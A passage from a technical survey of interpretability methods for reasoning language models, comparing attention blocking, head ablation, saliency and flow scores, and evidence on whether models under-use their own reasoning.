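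The blocking test replayed a reasoning trace while hiding one sentence at a time from all later tokens, in every layer and head. It measured the KL divergence between the blocked and original predictions at each later token, then averaged the logarithm of that divergence over each later sentence. A trace of 144 sentences needs 144 passes, whereas resampling every sentence would take about 14,400 continuations. In the base-16 trace, strong links ran from the decision to recheck the 20-bit answer (sentence 12) to the conflicting result (sentence 43) and its explanation (sentence 66). The test was run only on the Qwen model.

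The three methods agreed as follows, averaged over the 20 traces:

| Measures compared | Rank correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking and resampling, all sentence pairs | 0.20 | 0.12 to 0.27 |
| Blocking and resampling, sentences fewer than five apart | 0.34 | 0.27 to 0.40 |
| Receiver-head attention and resampling | 0.22 | 0.17 to 0.30 |
| Receiver-head attention and blocking | 0.19 | 0.10 to 0.28 |

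The agreement between blocking and resampling is consistent but weak. The two correlated positively in 19 of the 20 traces, but a correlation of 0.20 means one ranking accounts for about 4 percent of the variance in the other. Bogdan and colleagues consider the correlations substantial because resampling is noisy and the methods measure partly different things. Comparing two independent sets of continuations would show how much of the disagreement is noise. Without that comparison, a high blocking score for one pair of sentences is poor evidence that resampling would show the same link.

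They also describe blocking as isolating one sentence's direct effect on another, which is accurate only if "direct" means "not through changes in the wording". Blocking hides the sentence from every later token, so the internal vectors of the sentences in between also change, and those changes affect the sentence under study. The score therefore combines the direct effect with the indirect effects through those vectors.

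Wei and colleagues compared the Thought Anchors masking scores with their own deletion method on four reasoning models and five datasets. Deletion performed better in almost every case, although the two methods were nearly equal on logic puzzles. The evaluation favors deletion because it also deletes steps and measures log-probability. They also found that masking scores worked better without the logarithm, which treats a rise in divergence from 0.001 to 0.01 as equal to one from 0.1 to 1.

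### Removing the receiver heads

If receiver heads matter for reasoning, removing them should hurt performance more than removing other heads. Bogdan and colleagues tested this on 32 problems, with 16 attempts at each. The controls were randomly chosen heads from the same layers, which matters because receiver heads cluster in the later layers of this model.

With all 1,920 heads in place, the model answered 64.1 percent of questions correctly. Removing 128 receiver heads or 128 control heads made no significant difference. Removing 256 lowered accuracy to 48.8 percent for receiver heads and 52.7 percent for controls, with widely overlapping confidence intervals. The gap became significant only at 512 heads, where accuracy was 27.7 percent without the receiver heads and 37.3 percent without the controls. At that point, removing controls caused about three quarters as large a drop as removing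 receiver heads. Receiver heads seem to matter more than other heads, but most of the drop comes from removing about a quarter of the model's heads, whichever type they are.

### Blocking some layers and not others

*METER* blocked attention to find where in the network a model reads evidence. The model answers multiple-choice questions about a short passage, each with five options. Causal discovery questions are about an event's causes or effects, intervention questions are about what a new action would bring about, and counterfactual questions are about what would have happened if the past had been different. Annotators marked the evidence in each passage, and the experiment stopped the tokens of the answer options from attending to it.

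Blocking attention in layers 1 to 24 of Qwen3-4B cut accuracy on causal discovery from 0.827 to 0.579. Accuracy on intervention questions stayed at about 0.53, and accuracy on counterfactual questions also changed little. Blocking attention from layer 25 to the end did not change accuracy on any of the three tasks, apparently because the model had already copied the relevant information to the option tokens by that depth. A researcher who blocked only the deep layers would have wrongly concluded that the model did not use the evidence.

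The paper calls layers 1 to 24 shallow, but these are two thirds of the model's 36 layers, whereas Xu and colleagues count only the bottom quarter as shallow. The result therefore shows that the reading happens somewhere in the first two thirds. The two blocks also differ in size.

Accuracy on causal discovery remained far above the 0.2 expected from guessing. The block covered only the link from the evidence to the options, so the question's tokens could still attend to the evidence and pass information on, and the final position, where the model chooses an answer, could also attend to it. *METER* concludes that the model relies on general knowledge instead of the passage in the other two tasks, where scores did not change, but the evidence could also have reached the answer through these open routes. General disruption is a less likely explanation for the drop in causal discovery, because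 the same kind of block did not affect scores on the other tasks.

This experiment concerns a passage supplied by the user. The equivalent test for a model's own reasoning would block attention from the summary to one earlier step, in different groups of layers.

### Probing the end-of-thinking marker

Researchers can also change an attention link's strength without cutting it. Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, did this with the marker that ends the thinking segment. Early-exit methods insert this marker early to save computation, but the model may ignore it, keep reasoning in the answer section, and then write a second marker. With one such method, this happened in 16.3 percent of cases for the 14B R1 distilled model and 33.9 percent for QwQ-32B. It never happened in the cases they examined where the model had ended its own thinking.

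To test whether too little attention to the marker was responsible, they added a constant *α* to its attention logit. The change applied to every token *i* of the answer, in all layers *l* and heads *h*, with the marker at position *I*:

$$\tilde z^{(l,h)}_{i,I} = z^{(l,h)}_{i,I} + \alpha$$

A positive *α* strengthens the link, a negative *α* weakens it, and an *α* of minus infinity would block it. The 14B experiment used *α* = 4, which multiplies the marker's exponential term in the softmax by about 55. The share of cases with a second marker fell from 16.3 to 3.8 percent, and the average answer shrank from 1,252 to 667 tokens. With *α* = −4, the average answer grew to 1,658 tokens.

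The controls make this a stronger result than the length change alone. Koh and colleagues regenerated each answer from the same thinking text, so differences in the reasoning cannot explain the effect. Biasing attention toward the marker that opens the thinking segment, or toward the token ten places before the inserted marker, produced no clear reduction. Biasing attention toward the token just before the inserted marker made the problem worse. Preventing the model from writing a second marker lengthened answers to 2,189 tokens and reduced accuracy, so the second marker was a symptom of continued reasoning.

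Inserting the marker twice worked nearly as well as adding the bias. A duplicate with the same key would only double the exponential, whereas the bias multiplies it by 55, so the second marker probably has some influence beyond the extra attention.

The effect was smaller in QwQ-32B, where second markers fell from 33.9 to 28.0 percent. That model often produced them even when it skipped thinking, which suggests that it learned to do so in training. On the grade-school problems where the 14B model had resumed reasoning, using the bias to make it stop promptly lowered accuracy from 84.1 to 68.2 percent, presumably because the extra reasoning had been making up for what the early exit removed.

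The probe shows that attention to the marker helps determine when a model stops reasoning. It does not show whether the marker also carries the content of the reasoning, as Lan and colleagues proposed, because a marker that only signaled when to stop would produce the same results.

### When a block misleads

Blocking attention leaves a gap in the text unlike anything in the model's training data. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that their block makes the model process unnatural input, and *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention push internal vectors outside their normal range. Some of these shifts are harmless, but others activate pathways the model does not normally use, so an intervention can give the expected result for the wrong reason.

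Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether researchers could detect such cases. They planted hidden pathways in four language models that stayed inactive on every ordinary test prompt. Measuring how far the altered vector lay from its nearest normal neighbors did not help, and on one task it did worse than chance at picking out successes that depended on a planted pathway. A better test was to force later neurons back into their normal ranges and check whether the result persisted. This worked well when the pathway drove individual neurons outside those ranges, but was unreliable when only the combination of values was abnormal. Liu and Chen replaced internal vectors rather than blocking attention, but the same test could be applied after attention is blocked.

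If blocking attention does harm mainly by putting the model in an unnatural state, blocking irrelevant text should do about as much harm as blocking the step under study. The control is to block irrelevant text of the same length at a similar distance, ideally with similar attention weights. For head removal, the control is to remove a random set of heads from the same layers. In *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), removing heads with a supposed role in reasoning hurt Qwen3 models much more than removing random heads. A Mistral model's performance fell sharply in both cases, so the drop is weak evidence about the role of the chosen heads.

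*Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) found that models without selected heads sometimes never reached an answer, repeated operations, or mixed in quantities from the worked examples in the prompt. An accuracy score counts all of these as errors, but only some would suggest that the model had lost a particular piece of information, so the outputs are worth reading too.

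Redundant copies cause the opposite mistake, making a needed fact look unimportant. In the base-16 trace, the model computed 419,430 in sentence 32 and restated it in sentence 33, so hiding sentence 32 alone leaves the number readable. The sign of redundancy is that blocking each copy separately has little effect, while blocking them together has a large effect. Wei and colleagues also removed random pairs of steps, but this improved their rankings only slightly. Few of the 10,296 pairs in a 144-sentence trace would be copies of the same fact, and their additive model has no term for two steps that can replace each other.

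*Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) applied a joint block to a model that reasons in six continuous vectors, stopping the answer token from attending to any of the vectors or the markers around them in any layer or head. Accuracy on problems the model had previously solved fell from 100 to 3.8 percent, although the answer token could still attend to the original inputs. The information therefore reached the answer through these positions, but the joint block can't show which of them carried it.

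Other parts of the network can also compensate for a disabled head. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that when researchers disabled one attention layer, another took over some of its work. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found the same for individual heads, although the repair was incomplete.

Removing heads cumulatively and comparing the results with random removal helps expose such compensation. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) did this for models that count items in long inputs. Removing the heads that seemed to retrieve each item hurt performance more than removing random heads from the same layers, but mainly when many heads were removed. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that performance may decline more gradually in larger models because they have more capacity to compensate.

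A reasoning model can also recover in the text it writes, by correcting an error or rederiving a lost number. Bogdan and colleagues suggest this is one reason the model tolerated losing 128 heads. Applying the same block to a replayed trace and to new continuations would help distinguish the two kinds of recovery. If the block sharply changes predictions on the replayed trace but the model still reaches the right answer when it writes freely, the recovery probably happened in the new text.

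## Whether saliency and blocking identify the same steps

If saliency scores accurately predicted the effects of blocking attention, one saliency map could replace running the model separately for each step. A short calculation for a single attention head shows when the scores and the effects should agree.

### From the score to the block

Take one head with weights $a_j$ on the earlier tokens, and write $g_j$ for the derivative of the loss with respect to $a_j$. The saliency score of token *k* is $a_k g_k$, and deleting the token without adjusting the other weights changes the loss by about $-a_k g_k$. Real blocking also multiplies every other weight by $1/(1-a_k)$. Adding the two effects gives

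$$\Delta\mathcal{L}_{\text{block}} \approx -\frac{a_k\,(g_k - m)}{1-a_k}, \qquad m = \sum_j a_j\,g_j$$

Here *m* is the weighted mean of the derivatives over all tokens. The effect of blocking token *k* therefore depends on how that token compares with the tokens the head would attend to instead. The two formulas nearly agree when the token has a small weight and a derivative far from the mean.

The four-token example from the earlier sections has *m* = −0.340:

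| Earlier token | Weight | Derivative | Loss change from deleting | Loss change from blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start token | 0.644 | −0.02 | +0.013 | −0.580 |
| "hours" | 0.087 | −1.0 | +0.087 | +0.063 |
| "4" | 0.032 | −9.0 | +0.288 | +0.286 |
| "so" | 0.237 | +0.2 | −0.047 | −0.168 |

The saliency score predicts the effect of blocking the "4" almost exactly, but it fails badly for the start token, which has the lowest score of the four and the largest effect. It fails because it leaves out the extra weight that the "4" and the other words get when the start token is blocked. That change is too large for a linear estimate to be reliable.

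The product $a_k(g_k - m)$ happens to equal the derivative of the loss with respect to the attention logit $z_k$. Researchers who want to predict the effect of blocking could therefore differentiate with respect to logits instead of weights and divide by $1-a_k$, which needs no extra backward pass. For a whole step *S* with total weight $A_S$, the estimate becomes

$$\Delta\mathcal{L}_{\text{block}} \approx -\frac{\sum_{k\in S} a_k\,(g_k-m)}{1-A_S}$$

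If only the predicting token is blocked from attending to the step, the estimate for the whole model is the sum of this expression over all heads and layers, keeping each term's sign. Step-Saliency takes absolute values in each head, so its scores do not add up to that sum.

### High scores without effects, and effects without scores

Suppose a head gives weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to three tokens with identical value vectors, and the derivative is 2 for each. Their saliency scores are 1.0, 0.6 and 0.4. But *m* is also 2, so blocking any one of the tokens doesn't change the head's output. This result is exact, because every weighted average of identical vectors is the same vector. A similar case could occur in a long trace when the model has restated a number several times and one head attends to all the copies.

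A confident prediction causes the opposite error, where saliency underestimates the effect of blocking a step. Suppose the model is choosing between "4" and "5" as the next token, and step 3 alone puts the score of "4" ahead by 10. The probability of "4" is then 0.99995, so small changes in the scores hardly affect the loss, and the saliency of step 3 is about 0.00045. Blocking the step makes the two tokens equally likely and raises the loss by 0.69, about 1,500 times the saliency estimate.

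To illustrate the problem of redundant copies with the same example, suppose that step 5 repeats the number and that each of the two steps contributes 5 to the lead through a different head. Blocking either step alone lowers the probability only to 0.993, while blocking both lowers it to 0.5.

A normalized saliency map does better here than blocking one step at a time. Step-Saliency would assign each of the two steps half of the saliency in this row, correctly identifying both sources, but it would not show that the model needs only one of them.

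### Masking the tokens that carry the most flow

How often such cases arise is an empirical matter, and several studies have checked an attribution score by intervening on the text it ranks. Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Reasoning Flow?*, did this for FlowTracer, a method that uses only attention weights but follows indirect routes. It averages attention over heads and layers to get a single weight $W_{ik}$ for the influence of token *i* on a later token *k*. It then works backward from the answer, where *h* is 1, to find how much of each token's influence can reach the answer, and rescales the links accordingly:

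$$h(i) = \sum_{k>i} W_{ik}\,h(k), \qquad W'_{ik} = \frac{W_{ik}\,h(k)}{h(i)}$$

Rescaling makes the weights leaving each token add up to 1 and removes routes that never reach the answer. In the train example, suppose the answer's weight is 0.02 on step 3 and 0.5 on step 5, and step 5's weight on step 3 is 0.6. Then *h* is 0.5 for step 5 and 0.02 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.32 for step 3. About 94 percent of step 3's influence on the answer passes through step 5. FlowTracer sends one unit of flow from the question to the answer along these links and scores each token by the amount that passes through it.

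To test the scores, Dong and colleagues had Qwen3-4B-Base solve grade-school math problems from the GSM8K dataset. They then masked attention to 20 percent of the tokens, so that no information passed from them to later tokens, and had the model generate again.

| Tokens masked | Answer changed | Correctness reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Highest flow | 45.9% | 14.9% |
| Random | 29.5% | 4.5% |
| Lowest flow | 14.9% | 0.5% |

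The ranking clearly separates tokens that matter from tokens that don't, at least in groups of this size. In 31 percent of cases, however, masking high-flow tokens changed the answer without changing whether it was correct. Those answers must have been wrong to begin with, because a correct answer that changes becomes wrong. Wrong answers may change easily whichever tokens are masked, but the 14.9 percent figure for low-flow tokens suggests that this instability explains only part of the effect.

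High-flow tokens also tend to get a lot of attention, so masking them shifts more weight onto the remaining text (the denominator $1-A_S$ in the formula above). Masking low-flow tokens that get equal attention would show how much this shift affects the results.

Many of the high-flow tokens are punctuation marks, line breaks, operators and recurring variable names, whereas low-flow tokens are mostly ordinary nouns and verbs. Dong and colleagues interpret the high-flow tokens as places where the model gathers earlier context and passes it on. They also used the scores in reinforcement learning, giving the top 40 percent of tokens 1.5 times the usual weight in the training signal. An 8B model trained this way averaged 43.4 percent accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 39.4 percent for uniform weights and 41.3 percent when plain attention scores selected the tokens. The gain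 over plain attention scores suggests that the indirect routes add information. But the experiment tested which tokens are useful to train on, and Dong and colleagues explicitly do not claim that attention fully explains the model's reasoning.

### Removing the steps the answer attends to

In *ATTNPO*, Nie, Ding and colleagues (2026) looked for individual heads that distinguish essential steps from redundant ones while the model writes its final solution. They took correct traces for 300 fairly easy problems, had three large language models label each step, and kept only the labels on which all three agreed. For each head, they scored a step by the average attention its tokens received from the final solution. They counted how often an essential step outscored a redundant one from the same trace.

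The best head ranked the pair correctly 95 percent of the time in the 1.5B R1-distilled model and 96 percent in the 7B model. Most heads did no better than chance, which is another reason to distrust maps that average over all heads.

The labels come from other models that read the trace and marked the steps they judged essential, which may differ from the steps the reasoning model used. Removing steps tests this more directly. On harder problems from the 2024 AIME competition, Nie and colleagues removed either the 30 percent of steps with the highest scores from the best head or the 30 percent with the lowest, using traces with correct answers. They then prompted the model to stop thinking and write its solution. Removing high-scoring steps lowered pass@32, the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts, while removing low-scoring steps had little effect.

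Pass@32 is lenient because the model needs to reconstruct a missing step in only one of 32 attempts. A drop in pass@32 therefore suggests a substantial loss, especially since some of the remaining steps may repeat the deleted content.

The same scores guided training that penalized redundant steps. The 1.5B model's average accuracy on six benchmarks rose from 54.5 to 61.8 percent, while its traces shrank from 8,005 to 3,114 tokens. A similar length penalty without the attention scores reached 62.2 percent with 4,046 tokens, so most of the accuracy gain probably did not come from the scores. They seem to have shortened the traces further at nearly the same accuracy.

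### Necessary tokens and sufficient tokens

Blocking and removal both test necessity, which is whether the model does worse without something. A token can also be sufficient, meaning that it supplies useful information on its own. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) measured both with a method called MIST in *Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought*. To measure necessity, they set a token's vectors in the residual stream to zero and recorded the drop in the log-probability of the correct answer. To measure sufficiency, they ran the model on the question without any reasoning, copied one reasoning token's vectors into the final position, and recorded the gain.

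Across 100 reasoning chains for MATH problems, with a 1.5B Qwen model, the two rankings had a mean rank correlation of −0.07. Their top 30 percent of tokens overlapped by 28 percent, slightly less than expected by chance. Redundancy could explain part of this. If "4 hours" appears twice, neither copy is necessary, but either might be sufficient. A train's speed, by contrast, can be necessary without being sufficient, because the model must combine it with a distance to get an answer.

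To avoid a separate run for every token, Zhao and colleagues also derived a gradient estimate. For necessity at layer *l*, it multiplies the token's vector by the gradient of the answer's log-probability:

$$\hat\phi_i^{(l)} = \nabla_{h_i^{(l)}} \log p(a) \cdot h_i^{(l)}, \qquad \big|\text{error}\big| \le \tfrac12\,\beta\,\big\|h_i^{(l)}\big\|^2$$

The constant *β* bounds how sharply the gradient changes between the real vector and zero. The estimate has the same form as a saliency score, with a residual-stream vector in place of an attention weight. The bound limits the error from assuming a straight line, the same problem as in the confident-prediction example. Zeroing a vector does not directly cause any softmax rescaling, so the comparison does not need the correction involving *m*.

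On GSM8K, the estimate and the exact intervention agreed on 72 percent of the tokens in the top 30 percent for necessity, and on 81 percent of those in the top half. Chance agreement would be 30 and 50 percent, so both results are about 60 percent of the way from chance to perfect agreement. Agreement on sufficiency was slightly lower, at 68 and 76 percent. Zhao and colleagues also shrank vectors gradually on eight chains, looking only at the tokens and layers where zeroing had the largest effects. The median change stayed within about 10 percent of the straight-line prediction. These results are encouraging for shortlisting tokens with gradient scores, although more than a quarter of the top 30 percent would still be wrong. The model was small and wrote ordinary short chains of thought, and longer traces may have more redundancy.

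MIST, which combines the two scores, kept 75 percent of the numbers in a chain when it discarded half of the tokens. Attention rollout, which multiplies attention maps from successive layers, kept only 22 percent of them and favored common operators and function words. Zhao and colleagues think such heavily attended tokens carry little information, whereas Dong and colleagues treat similar tokens as central to the reasoning. Both could be right, because a comma's internal vectors may hold a summary of the preceding clause, which matters when a researcher masks the comma, even if the comma is useless as text.

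The compression results measure how useful the shortened chains are as training text. A 7B Qwen model lost an average of 2.4 points of accuracy on GSM8K after training on chains shortened with MIST, compared with 35.1 points when they were shortened with attention rollout. A model trained on solutions without their numbers would probably do badly, whatever the original model had used to reach its answers.

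### Steps a model can do without

In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) tested the importance of reasoning steps by removing many at once. They had tried removing single steps, replacing them with filler or a paraphrase, and replacing their internal vectors with averages from other contexts. In the vast majority of cases, none of these changes meaningfully affected whether the model could reach the correct answer. They attribute this to redundancy in the reasoning chains. When steps are redundant, only blocking them together reveals that the model relies on them.

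They therefore searched for a small core of steps from which the model could still answer correctly in at least four of five attempts. The model also had to assign the remaining text a reasonably high probability, which rules out cores that simply state the answer. They started from a prefix of the trace long enough to yield the answer and removed steps one at a time, restoring any step whose removal broke either condition. They ordered the removals by gradient scores between steps, by the judgment of another language model (Gemini 2.5 Pro), or at random.

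Across five reasoning models and two mathematics datasets, the gradient order left cores of 18 to 31 percent of the prefix. It beat the random order in nine of ten comparisons, but only by about 2 to 4 percentage points. Gemini's order was worse than random in all ten. Gradient scores evidently contain some information about which steps can be removed, though trial and error accounts for most of the reduction in the prefix. Random orders produce cores of similar size, which also suggests that many traces contain several different sets of steps that would suffice, so a step that is indispensable in one set may be absent from another.

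Gemini's poor result also gives some reason for caution about the labels that Nie and colleagues used, because it shows one language model reading a trace and judging poorly what could be removed. Unanimous labels from three models on easy problems may well be better, but the removal test is still the stronger part of their evidence.

Nikankin and colleagues then trained probes, small classifiers that use the reasoning model's internal vectors, to tell the core steps from the removable ones. The best probes were right roughly 80 percent of the time or more, where guessing would give 50 percent. Gemini stayed at or below 60 percent, even when it could read the text before and after each step. A step's internal vectors depend only on that step and earlier text, so the probes can identify a core step before the model has written the later steps that use it. Without the earlier context, probe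 accuracy fell by 10 to 20 percentage points.

Gradients helped produce the labels used to train the probes, which risks circularity. Repeating the experiment with labels from the random order gave accuracies of 75 to 83 percent, so the probes must be picking up more than the gradient ranking. Leaving out steps of intermediate importance made the task somewhat easier. The probes also show only that the vectors contain information about importance, not that later attention heads use it to determine what they attend to.

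### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers argued about a similar mismatch before reasoning models existed. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied small recurrent networks that read text word by word in both directions and then apply a single attention layer. They reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and changing them should change the prediction.

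Jain and Wallace found that attention did not agree consistently with either gradients or leave-one-out scores, which measure the effect of removing each word. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. On film reviews, attention correlated with gradients at 0.37 and with leave-one-out scores at about 0.30. On newsgroup posts, both figures were around 0.1. Gradients and leave-one-out scores agreed with each other considerably better. When the network processed each word separately before the attention layer, the correlation between attention and gradients rose to about 0.65 on both datasets. Jain and Wallace suspect that recurrent networks cause the low agreement because each word's vector already contains information from other words.

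They also searched for alternative weights that left the prediction almost unchanged, and often found them. In one negative review, the original weights emphasized "waste", while an alternative set emphasized "was" and gave the same prediction.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlations convincing but rejected the argument from alternative weights. The search had chosen new weights separately for every text, without testing whether any trained network would produce them. When a classifier weighs 179 words to produce a single number, many combinations of weights unsurprisingly give the same result. An explanation also doesn't have to be the only one to be valid.

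They also fixed all the attention weights at equal values and retrained. On one news dataset the F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, fell from 0.964 to 0.960, so the network had hardly needed attention there. When they trained complete networks to use different weights, the alternative weights were less extreme. They then used each set of weights to guide a simpler network. On sentences from film reviews, the original weights gave an F1 score of 0.824 and the alternatives 0.592, but on one medical dataset the two sets did equally well.

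Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, came closest to attention blocking. In trained classifiers, they set chosen attention weights to zero, rescaled the rest, and counted how many removals it took to change the decision. Removing items in order of attention weight took fewer removals than a random order but clearly more than ranking by gradient. Ranking by attention times gradient, the product that saliency maps use, often took slightly fewer still, which directly supports using that product in small networks. Single removals again revealed little, since in 84 to 90 percent of test cases the decision stayed the same whether the most attended sentence or a random one was removed.

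The argument that different attention weights can produce the same output probably matters least for reasoning traces. As *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) notes, the debate mostly concerned simple classifiers with one attention mechanism, unlike transformers. A reasoning model chooses among many thousands of tokens at each position, so arbitrary weights are less likely to preserve its output. Even in the older networks, searches for alternative weights were less successful on richer tasks. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) used a version of the search that failed to produce different weights for question answering or for inference between sentences. A review, *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021), describes a study in which attention agreed with other importance measures on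 tasks with two input texts but not on tasks with one.

The weak correlations are more relevant, because transformers also mix information across tokens in every layer. A head in a deep layer that attends to step 3 may be copying something that step 3's tokens took from the question. *The elephant in the interpretability room* also describes networks trained to put little attention on words they demonstrably relied on. Attention weights alone are therefore poor evidence that a model used or ignored a step. This criticism applies less to saliency maps than to methods such as StepFlow that use attention weights instead.

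A useful counterpart to the equal-weights test is to check that a model needed any reasoning steps before asking which ones it relied on. Nikankin and colleagues did this by keeping only problems that the model got wrong in at least four of five attempts without its reasoning.

### Which question each method answers

None of these studies compared Step-Saliency with attention blocking on the same traces. The nearest evidence is the partial agreement between gradient estimates and exact interventions in MIST, and the weak correlation between blocking and resampling that Bogdan and colleagues found. Accuracy gains from an intervention based on a map are a less direct test, since accuracy can improve for other reasons. Some disagreement is to be expected even from methods that work perfectly, because they answer different questions:

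| Method | Question it answers | Main way it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | How large a share of a head's attention goes to this position? | Ignores what the position contains |
| Attention times gradient | How would a tiny change in this link affect the loss? | Misses large effects when the model is confident, and ignores the rescaling of other weights |
| Flow through attention | Does this token lie on a heavily attended route from question to answer? | Treats attention as if it were information |
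| Blocking one step | Does the model need this step when everything else is available? | Shows little when another step holds the same fact |
| Blocking several steps together | Does the model need something that these steps contain? | Does not show which step supplied it |
| Deleting steps from the text | Can the model still answer from what remains? | The model may work out the missing content again |
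| Copying a token's vectors into a run without reasoning | Does this token help on its own? | Misses facts that help only in combination |
| Resampling a step | Would a different step here have led to a different answer? | Gives little credit to a step the model would have written later anyway |
| Probing internal vectors | Do the vectors contain information about the step's importance? | The model may not use that information |

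## The evidence that models under-use their own reasoning

The claim that a reasoning model under-uses its earlier reasoning can mean that later tokens give that reasoning little attention, or that the answer depends little on it. It can also mean that the reasoning contains something useful that has too little effect, so the model would do better if it drew on the reasoning more. Researchers often conflate these three claims, but each needs different evidence.

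| Claim | Applied to step 3 of the train problem | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Low attention | Later tokens give the step little weight | Attention weights |
| Low reliance | The answer stays the same when the step changes or disappears | Blocking, deleting or editing the step |
| Under-use | The answer would be right more often if the step had more effect | An intervention that raises the step's effect and accuracy along with it |

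If step 5 repeats the 4 hours, the summary may depend on step 3 without attending to it. If step 3 was a wrong turn, low reliance on it is desirable. Under-use is the hardest to establish because it requires a comparison with the same model drawing more on the step. The saliency patterns Xu and colleagues found, Shallow Lock-in and Deep Decay, don't provide that comparison. The accuracy gains from StepFlow, the intervention they based on those patterns, come closer.

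Much of the evidence concerns models neglecting the question or other material in the prompt, which doesn't establish that they under-use their own reasoning. A model could lose track of the prompt and still make good use of its own steps.

### Attention dilution

The softmax provides a simple reason to expect low attention. Wu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Does Deeper Reasoning Compromise Alignment?*, write the share of a head's attention that goes to the input *X*, when the model has already written the reasoning *Y*, as

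$$\alpha_{\text{input}} = \frac{\sum_{x\in X} e^{s_x}}{\sum_{x\in X} e^{s_x} + \sum_{y\in Y} e^{s_y}}$$

where *s* is the attention logit of each token. Every new reasoning token adds a term to the denominator. If all logits are equal and the question has 100 tokens, its share is 4.7 percent after 2,048 reasoning tokens and 2.4 percent after 4,096. The same arithmetic applies to an early reasoning step as later steps pile up.

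Wu and colleagues call this attention dilution, and their plots for Qwen3 models show attention to the input falling as the reasoning gets longer. Their claim that dilution is inevitable in models with rotary position embeddings is too strong, because dilution assumes the logits stay the same, and training can change them. In the example, a head could restore the question's share after 4,096 tokens by raising the question's logits by 0.69, which doubles their exponentials. Rotary embeddings encode distance by rotating queries and keys, which tends to weaken the logits of distant tokens, but some components rotate so slowly that a head can still look up distant text.

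To measure the consequences, they gave the models problems from AIME 2024 with different limits on thinking. They also made two harder versions of each problem, one with an irrelevant sentence added and one set within a story about a child asking a grandparent for help with homework.

| Model and limit on thinking tokens | Original problem | Irrelevant sentence | Story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, 0 | 20.8% | 18.8% | 14.2% |
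| Qwen3-8B, 4,096 | 31.7% | 25.0% | 19.2% |
| Qwen3-14B, 0 | 31.7% | 29.6% | 28.8% |
| Qwen3-14B, 4,096 | 49.2% | 43.3% | 32.9% |

The distractions reduced accuracy more when the models thought for longer. The story lowered the 14B model's accuracy by a relative 9 percent without thinking and 33 percent with the longest thinking limit. Wu and colleagues call this a collapse of alignment, meaning that the model departs from the original task. But more thinking still raised accuracy on every version, including the distracting ones. The experiment varied the length of the reasoning, not attention itself, so it does not establish that dilution caused the larger losses.

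Their remedy, repeating the question after the reasoning and just before the model wrote its answer, comes closer to testing under-use. On the distracting AIME problems, this raised accuracy by about 3 percentage points, or seven or eight more correct answers in 240 attempts. On 1,200 logic questions with an irrelevant sentence, the 8B model's accuracy rose from 58.1 to 61.4 percent and the 14B model's from 73.3 to 76.2 percent. A fixed reminder unrelated to the problem slightly lowered accuracy, so the gain did not come from extra text alone.

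However, repeating the question both attracts attention to it and lets the model reread it in light of its own reasoning. The causal mask prevents the original question's tokens from containing anything from the reasoning, but the second copy comes after the reasoning, so its tokens can draw on all of it. The result is therefore modest evidence that these models under-use the question when the prompt contains distractions, and it doesn't show whether they under-use their reasoning.

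### Lost in thought

In *RecaLLM*, Whitecross and Rahimi (2026) tested retrieval from the prompt more directly by giving models a long dictionary that paired numerical keys with random strings. In one version, the prompt stated the key and the model had to return its string. In the other, the key was the solution to a math problem, so the model had to reason before looking up the string. The models usually solved the math problem but then often returned the wrong string.

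In a follow-up, they took cases in which the model had found the right key and cut off its output where it began the lookup. They then restated the key and supplied the beginning of the dictionary entry exactly as it appeared in the prompt. The model only had to copy the string. These are the average accuracies for prompts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens:

| Model | Key stated in the prompt | Key found by reasoning | Key and start of entry restated |
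|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.6% | 27.1% | 40.7% |
| ProLong-8B | 79.5% | 7.7% | 22.2% |
| R1-distilled Llama 8B | 61.1% | 32.0% | 32.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.1% | 33.0% | 37.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 82.2% | 47.6% | 53.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking on | 72.9% | 53.4% | 52.5% |

In one case, Qwen3-8B correctly found the key 2880, listed more than 250 keys, and then invented a string. Given the key and the start of the entry, it invented the same string again. Whitecross and Rahimi conclude that the models mostly fail at copying, not at working out what to copy. They suspect that the related text the models write while reasoning distracts them, and call the effect "lost in thought".

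This is strong evidence of under-use, because the string appears only in the prompt and a model that used it properly would answer correctly. The cause is less certain, because part of the gap may come from the order of the information. When the prompt states the key before the dictionary, the model can mark the matching entry as it reads. It can't do this if it learns the key only afterward, and restating the key later doesn't change that.

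The amount of reasoning also does not explain every row. The R1-distilled model averaged about 2,000 fewer tokens when it had to solve a math problem to get the key than when it was given the key, yet its accuracy nearly halved. It attempted a lookup in only 41 percent of the cases where it had solved the math. A better control would always put the key after the dictionary and vary only the amount of reasoning in between.

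Whitecross and Rahimi then trained models to mark passages for recall. Inside a marked passage, the system allows only tokens that continue an exact match with the prompt or the model's earlier output. For prompts in the shorter range, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on the reasoning version rose from 23.0 to 97.6 percent. This gain shows that the information was recoverable, but it reflects both practice and forced copying, because the training included 2,000 problems of this type.

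The same experiment could test a model's use of its own reasoning if the dictionary entry appeared in an early reasoning step instead of the prompt. *AbridgeKV* did something similar with a planted four-digit value, but it tested whether compression preserved the value, not whether a long stretch of reasoning made it harder to retrieve.

### Choosing steps that attend to neglected ones

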